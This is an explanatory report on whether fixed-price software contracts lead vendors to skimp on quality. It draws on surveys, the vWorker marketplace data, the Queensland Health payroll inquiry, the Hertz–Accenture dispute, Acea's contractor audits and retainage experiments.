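In a 2016 survey of clients and providers, Jørgensen used a broader standard, whether the client benefited from the software. He followed up some of the findings with a second survey of 64 professionals. He found that finishing on time, within budget and with the specified functions was a poor guide to how much the client benefited.

For example, suppose the web form has to take a name, an address and a payment, and the developer delivers it on time and without faults, but most of the shop's customers prefer to order by telephone. Managers like those in Bangalore could fairly give the form the highest rating. The shopkeeper would report hardly any benefit, even though nobody had shaded quality.

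A survey of only 63 projects can also show a large difference by chance. If, for example, 10 of 20 fixed-price projects succeeded, compared with 30 of the other 43, the success rates would be 50 and 70 percent. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the contract made no difference. Respondents also knew how their projects had ended, which may have affected what they remembered.

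The survey suggests one way fixed prices could reduce benefits even when vendors don't skimp. Projects using agile methods, in which a team builds software in short rounds and adjusts its plans as it learns, generally did better than others. But agile projects did worse than average if the team could not change the scope or did not deliver frequently to the client. A fixed price makes the scope harder to change, so a vendor could build what the client originally asked for, without cutting corners, and still deliver something that no longer meets the client's needs.

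Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad (2017), in *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome*, studied two ways a contract could affect a project's outcome. The connection would be direct if a vendor did worse work because it keeps the savings, and indirect if the contract changed how people run the project, which then changed the result. *Benefits management and agile practices in software projects*, by Holgeid and Jørgensen, reports that the 2017 study linked greater benefits to a flexible scope, frequent deliveries, and attention to benefits during the project.

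Holgeid and Jørgensen found much the same in their own survey of 71 people at a Norwegian seminar on large agile projects. Respondents rated the client's benefits from −2 (very low) to 2 (very high). The median was 2 for the 50 projects with a flexible scope and 0.5 for the 18 without one. People who attend such a seminar may be inclined to favor agile methods.

A larger survey gives less reason to blame the contract itself. *Practices connected to perceived client benefits of software projects* (Holgeid and Jørgensen, 2020) collected information on 147 projects, including their use of contracts. The significant practices it lists are a plan for realising the benefits, work on benefits during the project, frequent deliveries, and an evaluation afterwards. Contract type is not among them, which could mean that it matters little or that it matters through these practices. In the second case,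 its own effect would tend to disappear from a statistical model that already includes them.

### How the winner's curse works

Clients who insist on a fixed price often choose the lowest bid as well, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. A very low bid can itself cause problems through the winner's curse. Even if vendors estimate the hours correctly on average, a client who picks a low bid will tend to get a vendor who underestimated them.

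Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* (2013), gives a formula for the size of the mistake:

expected overrun = (1 − r × Sₐ / Sₑ) × (1 − w).

Here w is the chosen vendor's estimate divided by the average estimate, so a low w means the client chose a low bid. The correlation between estimated and actual hours is r, which is 1 if the estimates track the actual hours perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to them. Sₐ and Sₑ are the standard deviations of the actual and estimated hours. The first bracket is the part of a low estimate that comes from error, and the rest comes from the vendor being able to do the job faster.

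In Jørgensen's example, the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual hours, and the client picks a bid at half the average. The expected overrun is

(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35,

or 35 percent.

For example, suppose the average estimate is 1,000 hours and the winner's estimate is 500. Of the 500-hour difference, 30 percent (150 hours) reflects real efficiency and 70 percent (350 hours) is error, so the job will probably take 850 hours. The 350-hour error is 35 percent of the average estimate, but 70 percent of the time the winner planned for.

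The table compares this with a market where vendors estimate much better. Estimated and actual hours have a correlation of 0.9 and vary by the same amount. The average estimate is again 1,000 hours.

| Winner's estimate | Expected hours in Jørgensen's example | Expected hours with better estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 970 | 910 |
| 750 | 925 | 775 |
| 500 | 850 | 550 |

A low bid is therefore much less worrying when vendors understand the job well, because it is more likely to come from a vendor that is actually faster. Jørgensen reports that the formula predicted overruns quite accurately in a set of real projects. The formula assumes that vendors' estimates are right on average. If they were typically 30 percent too low, he would expect the winner's estimate in his example to be 65 percent too low.

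Under a fixed price, the vendor pays for the extra hours if it underestimates a job. Suppose it estimates 500 hours at a cost of $50 an hour and bids $25,000, with no profit. If the job takes 850 hours, it costs $42,500, and the vendor is $17,500 short. The 10 to 15 percent that one Danish company adds for unexpected costs would cover only a small part of that, so the vendor must absorb the loss, charge for changes, or do less work.

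Jørgensen expects some vendors to do less work because of the loss, an effect that Hart and colleagues' model leaves out.

### Low bids in an online marketplace

Jørgensen tested his idea on records from vWorker, a website where clients posted small software jobs and developers around the world bid for them. The records covered 785,326 projects between 2001 and 2012. He excluded projects under $100 and projects with only one bidder, since those clients had no choice of developer. The main analysis used the remaining 111,487.

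He counted a project as a failure if the client rated it 3 or lower out of 10, or if it was cancelled after a dispute. By that definition, 28 percent failed. He measured a developer's skill by earlier clients' ratings and by the share of earlier projects that had failed.

Among developers with the same record, projects where the client chose a bid 25 percent below the average had 9 percent higher odds of failure. With that increase, a 28 percent chance of failure would become about 30 percent. This is a small effect, though nearly a third of clients chose bids at least that far below the average.

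A developer's track record made more difference. The odds of failure were 33 percent higher when 15 percent of a developer's earlier projects had failed than when 5 percent had. From the same 28 percent baseline, that would raise the chance of failure to about 34 percent.

Clients who focused on price also tended to choose less skilled developers. Jørgensen found a failure rate of 30 percent for projects whose developers had records typical of those chosen by the most price-conscious clients, and 22 percent for projects whose developers had records typical of those chosen by the least price-conscious. Low bidders were on average as skilled as high bidders, with zero correlation between price and skill, but the price-conscious clients had passed over more of the better-rated developers.

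Inexperienced clients might focus on price and also manage their projects badly. To account for this, Jørgensen added each client's history of failed projects to the analysis. Clients with a bad history had more failures, but the estimated effects of price and skill hardly changed.

The small effect that remains after allowing for skill fits the winner's curse, but it doesn't prove that losing money made developers cut corners. A developer who misunderstands a job may bid too low and then build the wrong thing despite trying to do good work. Clients' ratings also can't reflect faults the clients never noticed.

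Most of these jobs were tiny. The average fixed-price job on the site cost $146, and half cost $50 or less. Jørgensen found the same relationships among the largest tenth of the projects, but even those were small compared with a typical company system. He also compared low bids only with higher ones, so the study provides no evidence about whether hourly pay would have produced better software.

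### What a vendor stands to lose

The pressure to save money should be strongest where a fixed price exposes the vendor to large losses. Hoermann and colleagues measured the profits on 33,908 projects in which a German consulting business installed enterprise resource planning (ERP) software between 2004 and 2011. ERP software lets a company run its accounts, orders and stock from a single database. About a tenth of the projects had fixed prices.

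Hoermann and colleagues multiplied all the profit margins by the same undisclosed number to protect the vendor's secrets, so only the ratios between them are meaningful. The average margin was about 30 percent higher under fixed prices (47.3 compared with 36.5), but the standard deviation was about 70 percent larger (21.0 compared with 12.3). If the margins followed a bell curve, about 1.2 percent of fixed-price projects would lose money, compared with 0.15 percent of the others. The true shares are probably higher, because the analysis excluded the most and least profitable 1 percent of projects.

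Fixed-price contracts were therefore riskier for this vendor, but they also paid the vendor well for the risk. Losses were probably too rare to explain much skimping on quality, though a profitable vendor may skimp too.

The vendor doesn't seem to have earned much from change requests. On fixed-price projects, its revenue differed from the budget by only about 1 percent on average, compared with 27 percent on time-and-materials projects. Unless it recorded changes as separate projects or revised the budgets, it could raise its profit on a fixed-price project mainly by spending less. Some of that saving evidently came from experience in the client's industry, which raised margins about five times as much on fixed-price projects as on time-and-materials projects. Profit figures can't show whether lower quality accounted for some of the rest.

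The Indian vendor did less well from fixed-price contracts. Its average profit was more than twice as high on fixed-price projects, but those projects were also bigger. After controlling for size and other features, Gopal and Koka found that a fixed-price project earned less than a time-and-materials one. According to Hoermann and colleagues, an earlier study of 93 offshore projects, *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (2003) by Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, also found higher profits under time-and-materials contracts, other things being equal.

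### Who chooses the contract

Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan studied 93 projects in *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* (2008) and concluded that the Indian vendor would prefer a fixed price for larger and longer projects with bigger teams, even if fixed prices usually earned it less. The vendor would prefer time and materials when team members were likely to leave. Their explanation is that a vendor knows its own abilities better than the client does. If the client thinks a job will take 1,000 hours and the vendor knows it can finish in 800, the vendor can charge a fixed price for 1,000 and keep the difference.

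A vendor that seeks fixed prices for the jobs it is confident about will do well on those jobs anyway, which could produce the Bangalore result even if contracts had no effect on quality. Gopal and Koka's correction for contract choice should remove some of this bias, but statistical models tend not to capture a manager's private confidence.

Buyers may also choose fixed prices for simpler projects, which would make fixed-price software look better than it should. The theoretical model in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* (Dey, Fan and Zhang, 2010) implies that fixed prices often suit simple software projects, much as Bajari and Tadelis concluded about construction. The Bangalore projects don't fit this pattern particularly well, because the fixed-price ones had larger teams and requirements that were just as unstable.

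In Norway the bias could go the other way. If cautious clients demand a fixed price for the projects that worry them most, those projects will disappoint more often under any type of contract. Jørgensen's survey can't rule this out.

The vendors in these studies also differ in how often they work for the same client. The Bangalore firm had already done about ten projects for its average fixed-price client, and a vendor that hopes for more projects has a reason beyond the contract to do good work. On vWorker, only 11 percent of clients who received several bids chose a developer they had worked with before. Even if Gopal and Koka are right about their vendor, a client hiring a stranger for a single job may not get the same result.

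### An experiment that could settle it

The best test would assign contracts at random. Jørgensen and Grov (2021), in *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*, designed such an experiment to test whether hourly pay leads to better results than a fixed price. They invited 57 freelance developers to do a two-hour trial task, and 36 did it acceptably. They then split those 36 at random into two groups, asking one for proposals based on hourly pay and the other for proposals based on a fixed price.

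Random assignment prevents confident developers from choosing the fixed-price jobs. But even if all 36 developers had built the software, the experiment could have reliably detected only a gap of about one standard deviation, nearly twice the gap in Bangalore. Researchers would need about 54 projects under each type of contract to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as small as Bangalore's.

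Developers may also drop out if they dislike the contract they are assigned, which would make the two groups different again. A larger experiment could avoid most of this by asking every developer for both a fixed price and an hourly rate, and assigning contracts at random only after they had agreed to accept either. It could also give half of the jobs to the lowest bidder and half to a randomly chosen qualified bidder. Researchers could then measure the effect of choosing the lowest bidder separately from the effect of paying a fixed price.

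The inspectors should not know which contract each developer had. They would need to run tests the developers had never seen, try to break into the software, and ask another programmer to change it. Otherwise the experiment would measure only the quality that a fixed-price vendor already has good reason to provide. Asking clients a year later whether they were still using the software would also help, since that is closer to what Jørgensen's respondents were judging.

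Researchers are unlikely to commission 108 copies of a large company system, but the US order that made fixed prices the default for federal agencies in April 2026 may offer a substitute. If some agencies change their software contracts sooner than others, researchers could compare how quality changes in each, much as Decarolis did with public works in Italy. They should include all of an agency's software projects, even those that stay under time and materials, because officials will probably seek exceptions for the hardest ones.

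## How do software vendors treat the statement of work and acceptance testing?

Staff at some software vendors have admitted that, under fixed-price contracts, their companies deliver the least that the statement of work allows and charge extra for everything else. Buyers may share the blame for lax acceptance testing. On a disastrous payroll project for public hospitals in Australia, officials and the vendor repeatedly relaxed the acceptance criteria together.

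### How each side takes advantage

The Danish vendors that Kautz studied sometimes cut functions from fixed-price projects without asking the customer. This is more serious than holding the customer to the exact words of the statement of work, because the customer has paid for the functions and may not notice that they are missing. For example, if a shop's web form was supposed to remember returning shoppers' addresses, the shopkeeper may not discover that it doesn't until a shopper returns. The developers talked about cutting functions, but not about cutting tests.

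Hourly pay led to different faults. One project manager said his company was less strict with customers who were slow to supply what it needed, because "it's them who pay when we are busy waiting". Developers also added features nobody had ordered, which the industry calls gold plating. They all put this down to professional pride, but one also mentioned the extra pay for working evenings. Gold plating can improve software, but the customer pays for improvements she did not choose.

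Vendors said customers took advantage too. Under a fixed price, some customers were slow to provide a computer or release the staff who understood the business, since the vendor bore the cost of the delay. Some also demanded extra features late in the project, and one developer described working up to 60 hours a week as a result. Under time-and-materials contracts, customers questioned the hours and sometimes resisted paying.

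A vendor that sticks to the exact wording of a contract may therefore be protecting itself. Some vendors also listed the customer's duties in the contract, and one project leader set the week each duty was due because he thought he could not otherwise keep to his fixed price.

New customers nearly always asked for a fixed price because they did not yet trust the vendor's estimates. Customers who felt cheated under an hourly contract were unlikely to accept another one. Fixed-price projects may have more disputes partly because the two sides are more often strangers or already suspicious of each other.

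Kautz found his twelve interviewees through a business school's alumni association and his own professional network. Their accounts can show that this conduct exists, but not how common it is. Their admissions about their own companies are more convincing than their complaints about customers, whom he did not interview.

### Limiting changes in the contract

A customer and vendor can agree in advance what will happen if the customer wants something new. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, studied 270 contracts between a large international bank and its software vendors. About a third were not ordinary fixed-price or time-and-materials contracts.

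| Contract | Changes to the specification | What the bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed-price | None allowed | The agreed price |
| Standard fixed-price | Allowed through a set procedure | The agreed price, plus a negotiated price for each change |
| Mixed | Depends on the part of the system | A fixed price for some parts and daily rates for others |
| Time-and-materials with a price ceiling | The two sides settle the details as they go | Daily rates up to the ceiling |
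| Time-and-materials | The two sides settle the details as they go | Daily rates |

Suppose a shopkeeper realises after signing that her web form must also accept gift vouchers. Under a standard fixed-price contract, she can ask for a change, but the vendor may overcharge her, as a builder can for a drain missing from the drawings. Under a firm fixed-price contract, she has to wait until the form is finished, when she can ask several vendors to bid on the addition.

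A ban on changes also stops the customer from pressing for free extras. But it gives the vendor no reason to read the original wording generously, and that wording matters more when nobody can correct it. Managers at the bank said they seldom used contracts that ban changes because these require the most complete design. Fink and colleagues argue that the ban makes sense when the requirements are very certain and the bank does not yet know the vendor well. Their study explains the bank's choice of contracts but does not show whether the software was better.

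### A payroll system without an agreed scope

In December 2007, the Australian state of Queensland signed a contract with IBM that included a new payroll system for Queensland Health, which runs the state's public hospitals. The existing system was ageing, and officials feared it might stop paying staff. They wanted a basic replacement quickly and a fuller one later.

The Queensland Health payroll project went so badly that the state held a public inquiry, led by a retired judge. The state's premier told parliament that the inquiry had held 36 days of public hearings and examined 60 witnesses (Newman, 2013). The judge's report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (Chesterman, 2013), describes in unusual detail how the vendor and the buyer argued over the statement of work.

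The contract price for the basic system was A$6.2 million. The state eventually paid IBM A$25.7 million, and the work took three times as long as planned. The two sides agreed to about 220 changes, and the state paid for many of them, so the arrangement seems to have worked like a fixed price with separate payment for extras.

IBM and the state had about a month to decide what the system should do. An executive at another Australian health service told the inquiry that the same step had taken three years on a successful project there. IBM planned to build on a payroll system from the state's housing department, which had only a few sets of pay rules and did not schedule shifts. Queensland Health had 221 sets. IBM's staff did not watch payroll clerks do their jobs, apparently because there was no time.

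IBM protected itself by warning in its statement of work that several questions were still open and that the answers might change the scope. Chesterman found that IBM had left the scope vague because this suited its "short-term commercial interests". Some officials assumed that IBM had promised to provide whatever was needed for a payroll system that paid staff correctly. Chesterman called this view "unjustified and grossly negligent", because IBM had told them where its obligations stopped.

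In mid-2008, the state paid IBM A$1.88 million for a delay caused by a dispute over how the payroll would connect to the hospitals' finance system. A year later, it agreed to pay A$9 million, more than the original price of the whole system, for a single change that was supposed to settle the scope for good but did not.

The state had been in a strong position before it agreed to that payment. In late 2008, it had made an earlier change conditional on IBM proving that the system could run the payroll fast enough and apply the pay rules, and IBM would be in default if it failed. But the state extended the deadline three times, and IBM had still not passed the speed test when talks about the larger payment began. Chesterman concluded that the state had given up valuable rights without properly considering them.

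The state paid about A$3.4 million for changes that resulted from new laws and later events, such as a new pay agreement, rather than from poor planning or sharp practice. Much of the rest covered things that any hospital payroll would need. Chesterman wrote that the system as first defined would have "failed entirely to function", so banning changes would have left the state with a useless system.

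IBM's first price for the wider government program also proved too low. By October 2008, its estimates implied a total of about A$181 million, almost double its bid and about what its rival Accenture had offered. This resembles construction projects where the price rises after a low bid wins, though it doesn't prove that IBM planned the increase.

### Relaxing the acceptance criteria

The test plan for the payroll system graded defects from Severity 1, which stopped the system working, to Severity 4, which was cosmetic. Incorrect pay was a Severity 2 defect. User acceptance testing, in which the buyer's side tries out software on realistic cases, was supposed to begin only after IBM had fixed all Severity 1 and 2 defects from earlier tests, and to end only after IBM had fixed any new ones.

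| Stage of acceptance testing | Original rule | What IBM and the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Start of third round, May 2009 | No Severity 1 or 2 defects | Started with numerous Severity 2 defects |
| Start of fourth round, September 2009 | No Severity 1 or 2 defects | Moved some defects to Severity 3 and started with 11 Severity 2 defects |
| End of fourth round | All Severity 1 and 2 defects fixed | Changed the rule in December 2009 to require only a plan for managing Severity 2 defects, and declared that the system had passed |

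The four rounds of testing found 2,422 defects. IBM objected that the raw number was misleading, and some of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. Brett Cowan, an outside tester working for Queensland Health, put these at about 20 percent, and IBM's test manager put them at about 24 percent of the Severity 2 defects. Subtracting a quarter of the total would still leave about 1,800.

Changing the severity of a defect can be reasonable. For example, an error that payroll clerks can correct by hand may not need to delay the launch. David Manfield, an expert who gave evidence to the inquiry, said the practice was generally acceptable if the managers documented it well, but that somebody still had to fix the defect. The only reason given in a July 2009 briefing for downgrading a group of defects was that the two sides had agreed to do it.

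Much of this was not quality shading, because the state knew about the defects and agreed to proceed. The state was willing to change the acceptance criteria, so IBM did not need to hide incorrect pay.

The two sides also disagreed about what to test. IBM had listed each requirement with the tests that covered it, which is normal practice. Queensland Health rejected the list because it left out things the hospitals needed. It told Cowan to ignore the list, and he instead checked whether realistic cases produced the correct pay.

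Chesterman concluded that testing only against IBM's list would have missed very many defects. IBM argued that "defect" should cover only failures to meet requirements the customer had given it. By that definition, software that pays a nurse the wrong amount has no defect if the customer gave no requirement covering that payment, just as a garden wall with weak mortar has none if nobody specified the mortar.

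IBM was also responsible for testing the system before it reached the hospitals' testers. In December 2008, an outside audit found that IBM had not yet run 90 of the planned tests. In April 2009, the auditors found that many requirements on IBM's list had no linked tests. The state accepted IBM's test report about a week later.

IBM then made many more changes to the software. It retested the parts it had changed and any others it expected the changes to affect, but did not repeat the full test. Cowan asked for a full test and said that an IBM manager told him, "We will not go back to that". Chesterman found it likely, but "no higher than that", that IBM either had not tested the system properly or had not fully tested the version that went live. IBM's managers denied that the later defects showed poor testing. The finding does not establish that IBM was trying to save money.

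### The launch and the question of blame

In January 2010, Cowan told the state that it could delay the launch for a full test or accept that the system would have many problems. Manfield said he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project". The state launched the system on March 14 anyway, because officials were more worried about the old one failing. The new system was slow and unreliable, and a large number of hospital staff got the wrong pay or none at all.

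KPMG estimated that running the system would cost A$416.6 million over the three years to June 2013, according to Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster*. Technology Decisions' *Queensland Government bans IBM from future contracts* (2013) put the eventual cost at about A$1.2 billion. Both figures include years of running a payroll, so the common comparison with the original price of A$6.2 million greatly overstates the overrun on IBM's contract.

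Chesterman blamed both sides. He called Queensland Health "passive, perhaps lazy" in explaining what it needed, and found that the project had many committees but no clear leadership. Officials seemed to think hiring a single main contractor relieved them of responsibility for the result. He also found that IBM, which was managing the project as well as building the system, should have done more than follow instructions.

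IBM told the inquiry that it could determine correct pay only from the rules its customer supplied. It also said it had urged the state to stop changing the scope, and attributed the payroll errors to problems outside the software. Chesterman accepted that other problems existed but concluded that IBM's system had contributed materially to the errors. IBM rejected the inquiry's findings, as iTnews reported, and Queensland banned the company from future state contracts.

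Queensland sued IBM in December 2013. Two years later, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a 2010 settlement between the two sides had released IBM from the claims. The court therefore did not decide whether IBM's work had met the contract.

### Why testing is easy to cut

A vendor can save money on testing because software looks the same without it. A customer will probably notice a missing payment page the first time she tries the form, but she will notice a missing test only if it would have caught a fault, which may not appear until after she has accepted the work.

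Testing also comes late in most projects, so it can lose time when earlier work overruns. If a team plans eight months of programming and two of testing, a six-week delay in programming leaves about two weeks for tests unless the deadline moves. In Queensland, the third round of acceptance testing instead ended more than seven weeks late, and the two sides then relaxed the criteria to keep the project moving.

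No team can test everything. Queensland Health had about 300 pay rules, and a nurse could have overtime, an on-call shift and a day off in the same fortnight. Testing every pair would take up to 44,850 tests, not counting different kinds of staff or combinations of three rules. Someone has to choose which cases to test, and a vendor that chooses for itself can avoid the difficult ones.

Suppose there are 100 reasonable tests for a web form and the form would fail 20 of them. If the customer picks ten at random, the chance that the form passes all ten is about 10 percent. If the vendor picks, it can choose the 80 tests the form passes and report no failures. Every reported result would be true, but the customer would not learn about the 20 tests the form fails.

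A vendor can produce the same report without meaning to deceive anyone. Programmers tend to test the cases they thought of while writing the software, which are the cases most likely to work. Cowan's tests in Queensland were useful partly because people who knew the hospitals' pay rules helped choose them.

A fixed-price vendor still has reason to test for faults that it would have to repair for free. It gains most by skipping tests of behavior that the acceptance criteria leave out, such as what the form does when two customers buy the last item at once. To find out how much testing vendors skip, researchers would need to compare testing hours and untested functions across similar projects with tight and generous budgets. Neither Kautz's interviews nor the Queensland inquiry can provide that comparison.

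### The dispute between Hertz and Accenture

In April 2019, the car rental company Hertz sued the consulting firm Accenture over a new website and mobile apps. Judge Pauley summarised the complaint that October in *Hertz Corporation v. Accenture LLP*. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so his summary does not establish what happened.

Hertz said it had paid Accenture more than $32 million. Accenture had promised to launch the website in December 2017 but twice asked for more time, and Hertz replaced Accenture in 2018. Hertz alleged that it then discovered Accenture had run only selected tests, which tended to hide the poor quality of its work. It also alleged that Accenture had marked parts of the program as comments, which computers ignore, so tests could not reveal faults in those parts.

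Judge Pauley dismissed Hertz's claim that Accenture had engaged in deceptive practices, partly because Hertz accused Accenture of misrepresenting its testing without specifying what Accenture had said about it. He did not decide whether the testing was adequate, and Hertz's claim for breach of contract continued. The case was still active in April 2020.

Accenture disputed Hertz's account in July 2019, saying that Hertz had given no specific examples of the testing problems and was itself responsible for user acceptance testing, according to a summary by Belden, a consultant. Marketing-Interactive's *Accenture files motion to dismiss Hertz's lawsuit in its entirety* reports that Accenture also planned to counterclaim for unpaid invoices.

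Accenture also said that Hertz had paid it for time and materials, not a fixed price. If so, Accenture could have billed Hertz for more testing. But a vendor paid by the hour may still skip tests to meet a deadline or to avoid exposing bad work. If Hertz's allegations were also true, the case is an example of minimal testing without a fixed price.

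## What reduces quality shading, and what does it cost?

An electricity company in Rome got much better work from its contractors by telling them that their inspection results would count when they bid for future contracts, and it apparently paid little or nothing extra. In laboratory experiments, holding back part of the price and letting buyers pass over the lowest bidder also raised quality, but prices rose too.

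### Scoring contractors on their earlier work

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. It hires contractors to maintain and upgrade its power grid, and used to choose them on price alone. After fatal accidents on its work sites, it changed how it inspected the contractors' work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) followed the results for ten years.

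Before October 16, 2007, Acea's auditors wrote a memo about each site. From that date, they used tablet computers to mark 136 items as passed, failed or impossible to inspect. The items covered materials, machinery, safety and the legal status of the workers, and a typical visit scored about 34 of them. Acea randomly chose the sites each week and the three auditors for each visit, which made it harder for a contractor to prepare for an inspection or befriend an inspector.

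At first Acea did not tell the contractors why it had changed the audits. On December 20, 2007, it announced that it planned to use the results in awarding contracts, and it held four more meetings about the plan over the next 13 months. It told each firm its own rating privately and showed everyone the spread of ratings. The new auctions did not begin until mid-2010, partly because Acea needed more audit data and partly because its staff disagreed about whether the scheme was legal.

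In the new auctions, the contract went to the bidder with the highest score:

score = 0.75 × (1 − price / reserve price) + 0.25 × rating.

The reserve price is the most Acea would pay. A contractor's rating is the share of audited items it passed in the previous 12 months, with the most important items counting five times as much as the least important. On a job with a reserve price of €500,000, a contractor with a rating of 0.9 could charge about €16,700 more than one with a rating of 0.8 and tie with it.

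Contractors passed only about 25 percent of the items before the announcement. The pass rate rose to more than 80 percent before the first new auction and later settled at about 90 percent. The table shows some of the largest categories.

| Share of items passed | Before the announcement | After it, under price-only auctions | During the scoring auctions | After the scoring auctions ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
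| Orderly work site | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Carrying out the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

Inspection alone does not seem to explain the improvement, because the new audits had been running for two months before contractors learned their purpose. Andreyanov and colleagues also ran a statistical test for sudden changes without specifying a date in advance, and it identified the month of the first announcement.

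Contractors also improved most on the items that counted most toward their ratings. Item weights ranged from 2 to 10. Before the announcement, each extra point of weight was associated with a pass rate about 2.5 percentage points lower, so contractors were doing worst on the items Acea cared about most. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with a pass rate about 1.3 percentage points higher. Contractors also did better on items they could fix within a month at little cost, such as missing helmets or warning signs.

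That is encouraging if the weights are right, but it also means that contractors were directing their effort at the items on the list. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect them to neglect anything the list left out. Acea tried to prevent this by covering everything relevant in its 136 items, which is easier for a company that has bought the same kind of work for years than for someone commissioning their first website.

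### Fewer blackouts

To test whether contractors' better audit results reflected better work or only skill at pleasing the auditors, Andreyanov and colleagues looked at blackouts, which did not count toward the ratings. They compared the change in blackouts at Acea after 2007 with the change at other large Italian electricity distributors.

Relative to those companies, Acea's customers each had about 43 fewer minutes of long blackouts and about one fewer short blackout a year. Planned power cuts increased, probably because Acea was doing more maintenance. The improvement came gradually because better cable joints prevent blackouts only after contractors have installed them across much of the grid.

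Acea's water business did not adopt the new audits, and its leaks did not fall relative to those of other water companies. Better management across Acea would probably have helped both businesses, so this difference makes the audits a more likely cause of the fall in blackouts. But only one company introduced the system, and the comparison can't rule out some other change in its electricity business at about the same time.

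The audits also can't show how much of the original problem was quality shading. A contractor may leave out a warning sign to save money or because nobody has ever complained that it was missing. Either way, contractors could evidently have done much better work all along.

### Why prices did not rise

Acea's prices at first fell by 6 to 7 percent of the reserve price compared with those at other Italian public buyers, even though contractors could be expected to charge for better work. Only a firm with a current contract could be audited and build up a rating, so contractors had a new reason to want the work. By early 2009 most had good ratings, and prices returned to about their previous level. In an earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) described prices in this later phase as higher, but found no significant change overall.

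Prices during the scoring auctions were again lower, by 3 to 5 percent of the reserve price. This could happen because scoring makes a careful firm a more serious rival to a cheap one. Suppose two contractors want a job with a reserve price of €500,000. The first can do it for €350,000 and has a rating of 0.80. The second needs €380,000 and has a rating of 0.95. If only price matters, the first can win by bidding just under €380,000. Under Acea's formula, the second contractor's better rating is worth €25,000, so the first has to bid below €355,000 to be sure of winning, which saves the buyer €25,000.

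A larger gap in ratings could instead raise the price. If the second contractor's lead were worth €40,000, it could win with a bid just under €390,000, and the buyer would pay about €10,000 more than in a price-only auction. The effect on prices therefore depends on which firms bid.

Andreyanov and colleagues estimated both effects from 34 of the scoring auctions. The winners had slightly higher costs than the winners of price-only auctions would have had, but their expected profit was about 12 percent lower. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so there was no clear difference in price. Contractors also had to pay for their earlier improvements, so they bore much of the reform's cost.

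The finding that Acea paid no more is less certain for the period just before the scoring auctions, when the margin of error was about nine percent of the reserve price. Even so, Andreyanov and colleagues value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year, while their worst-case estimate of the increase in contract prices is €2.2 million. Acea told them that the new audits cost no more than the old ones.

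The estimated safety benefit, €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, is much harder to believe. It relies on an old rule of thumb that one worker dies for every 200,000 to 300,000 small safety lapses, which implies that the reform prevented between 0.54 and 0.82 deaths a year. At that rate it would prevent at least eight deaths in 15 years, but a search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs over a 15-year period. Some of those years came after the reform, and newspapers may have missed some deaths, but the rule of thumb probably exaggerates the benefit.

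### Why Acea gave up the scoring rule

Acea dropped the scoring auctions in 2011, after about a year. Andreyanov and colleagues attribute the decision to strong opposition from contractors and to Italian and European rules that required buyers to score the bid, not the bidder's history. The contractors' opposition is understandable if the auctions reduced their profits.

Acea went back to choosing on price but kept the audits, and it gave its inspectors the power to suspend work if they found serious problems. Contractors still passed about 90 percent of the items in 2017. They may have feared suspension, or had no reason to undo improvements they had already paid for. Either way, Acea kept most of the benefit without the rule that contractors disliked, although they probably wouldn't have improved so much if they hadn't expected that rule.

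Acea may also have lost some bidders because of the reform. Of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only three new ones appeared. The 36 firms left gradually, and the average auction still attracted about 11 bids because the remaining firms bid more often. To avoid shutting out firms that were new or had few recent audits, Acea gave them the average rating of the other bidders.

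Other public buyers would need permission to copy the system. US federal agencies have recorded and shared evaluations of their contractors since a law passed in 1994. In *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids*, Todesco explains that a 2014 directive let buyers in Europe use past performance to limit who may bid. But Andreyanov and colleagues say that in practice this covers only extremely serious misconduct.

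### Holding back part of the price

A buyer with no further contracts to offer can still use retainage, which means withholding part of the price until she has seen the work. Nineteenth-century British railway companies held back 20 percent, and 3 to 10 percent is typical today.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in Procurement Contracts with Retainage* (Walker, Katok and Shachat) tested the idea on 162 students at an American university. In each of 30 rounds, two sellers could bid to supply one buyer, and the lower bid set the price. If the buyer accepted that price, the winning seller chose between low quality, which cost 30 points to produce and was worth 35 to the buyer, and high quality, which cost 40 and was worth 80. Partners changed every round, so sellers could not build a reputation.

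One group of buyers paid the full price in advance. The other two groups held back 50 or 75 percent of it, saw the quality, and then decided how much of the withheld money to release, with no obligation to release any.

| | Nothing withheld | 50% withheld | 75% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries that were high quality | 6% | 30% | 50% |
| Average price | 35.1 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Auctions with no bids | 0% | 0% | 22% |
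| Withheld money released after low quality | – | 6% | 16% |
| Withheld money released after high quality | – | 32% | 40% |
| Buyer's average profit | 2.8 | 15.8 | 31.4 |
| Seller's average profit | 4.4 | −0.3 | −8.8 |

Retainage clearly improved quality. It would have made no difference if everyone had been selfish, because buyers would have kept all the withheld money and sellers would have had no reason to spend an extra 10 points on quality. But enough sellers expected buyers to treat them fairly that they risked the extra spending.

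Sellers' trust in buyers was often misplaced. When a buyer withheld half of a typical price, high quality earned the seller about 7 or 8 points more in released money than low quality did, but cost 10 points more to provide. When the buyer withheld 75 percent, high quality earned about 10 or 11 points more, which barely covered the extra cost. In the last 20 rounds, half of the buyers who held money back either kept all of it after receiving high quality or released too little to cover the seller's costs.

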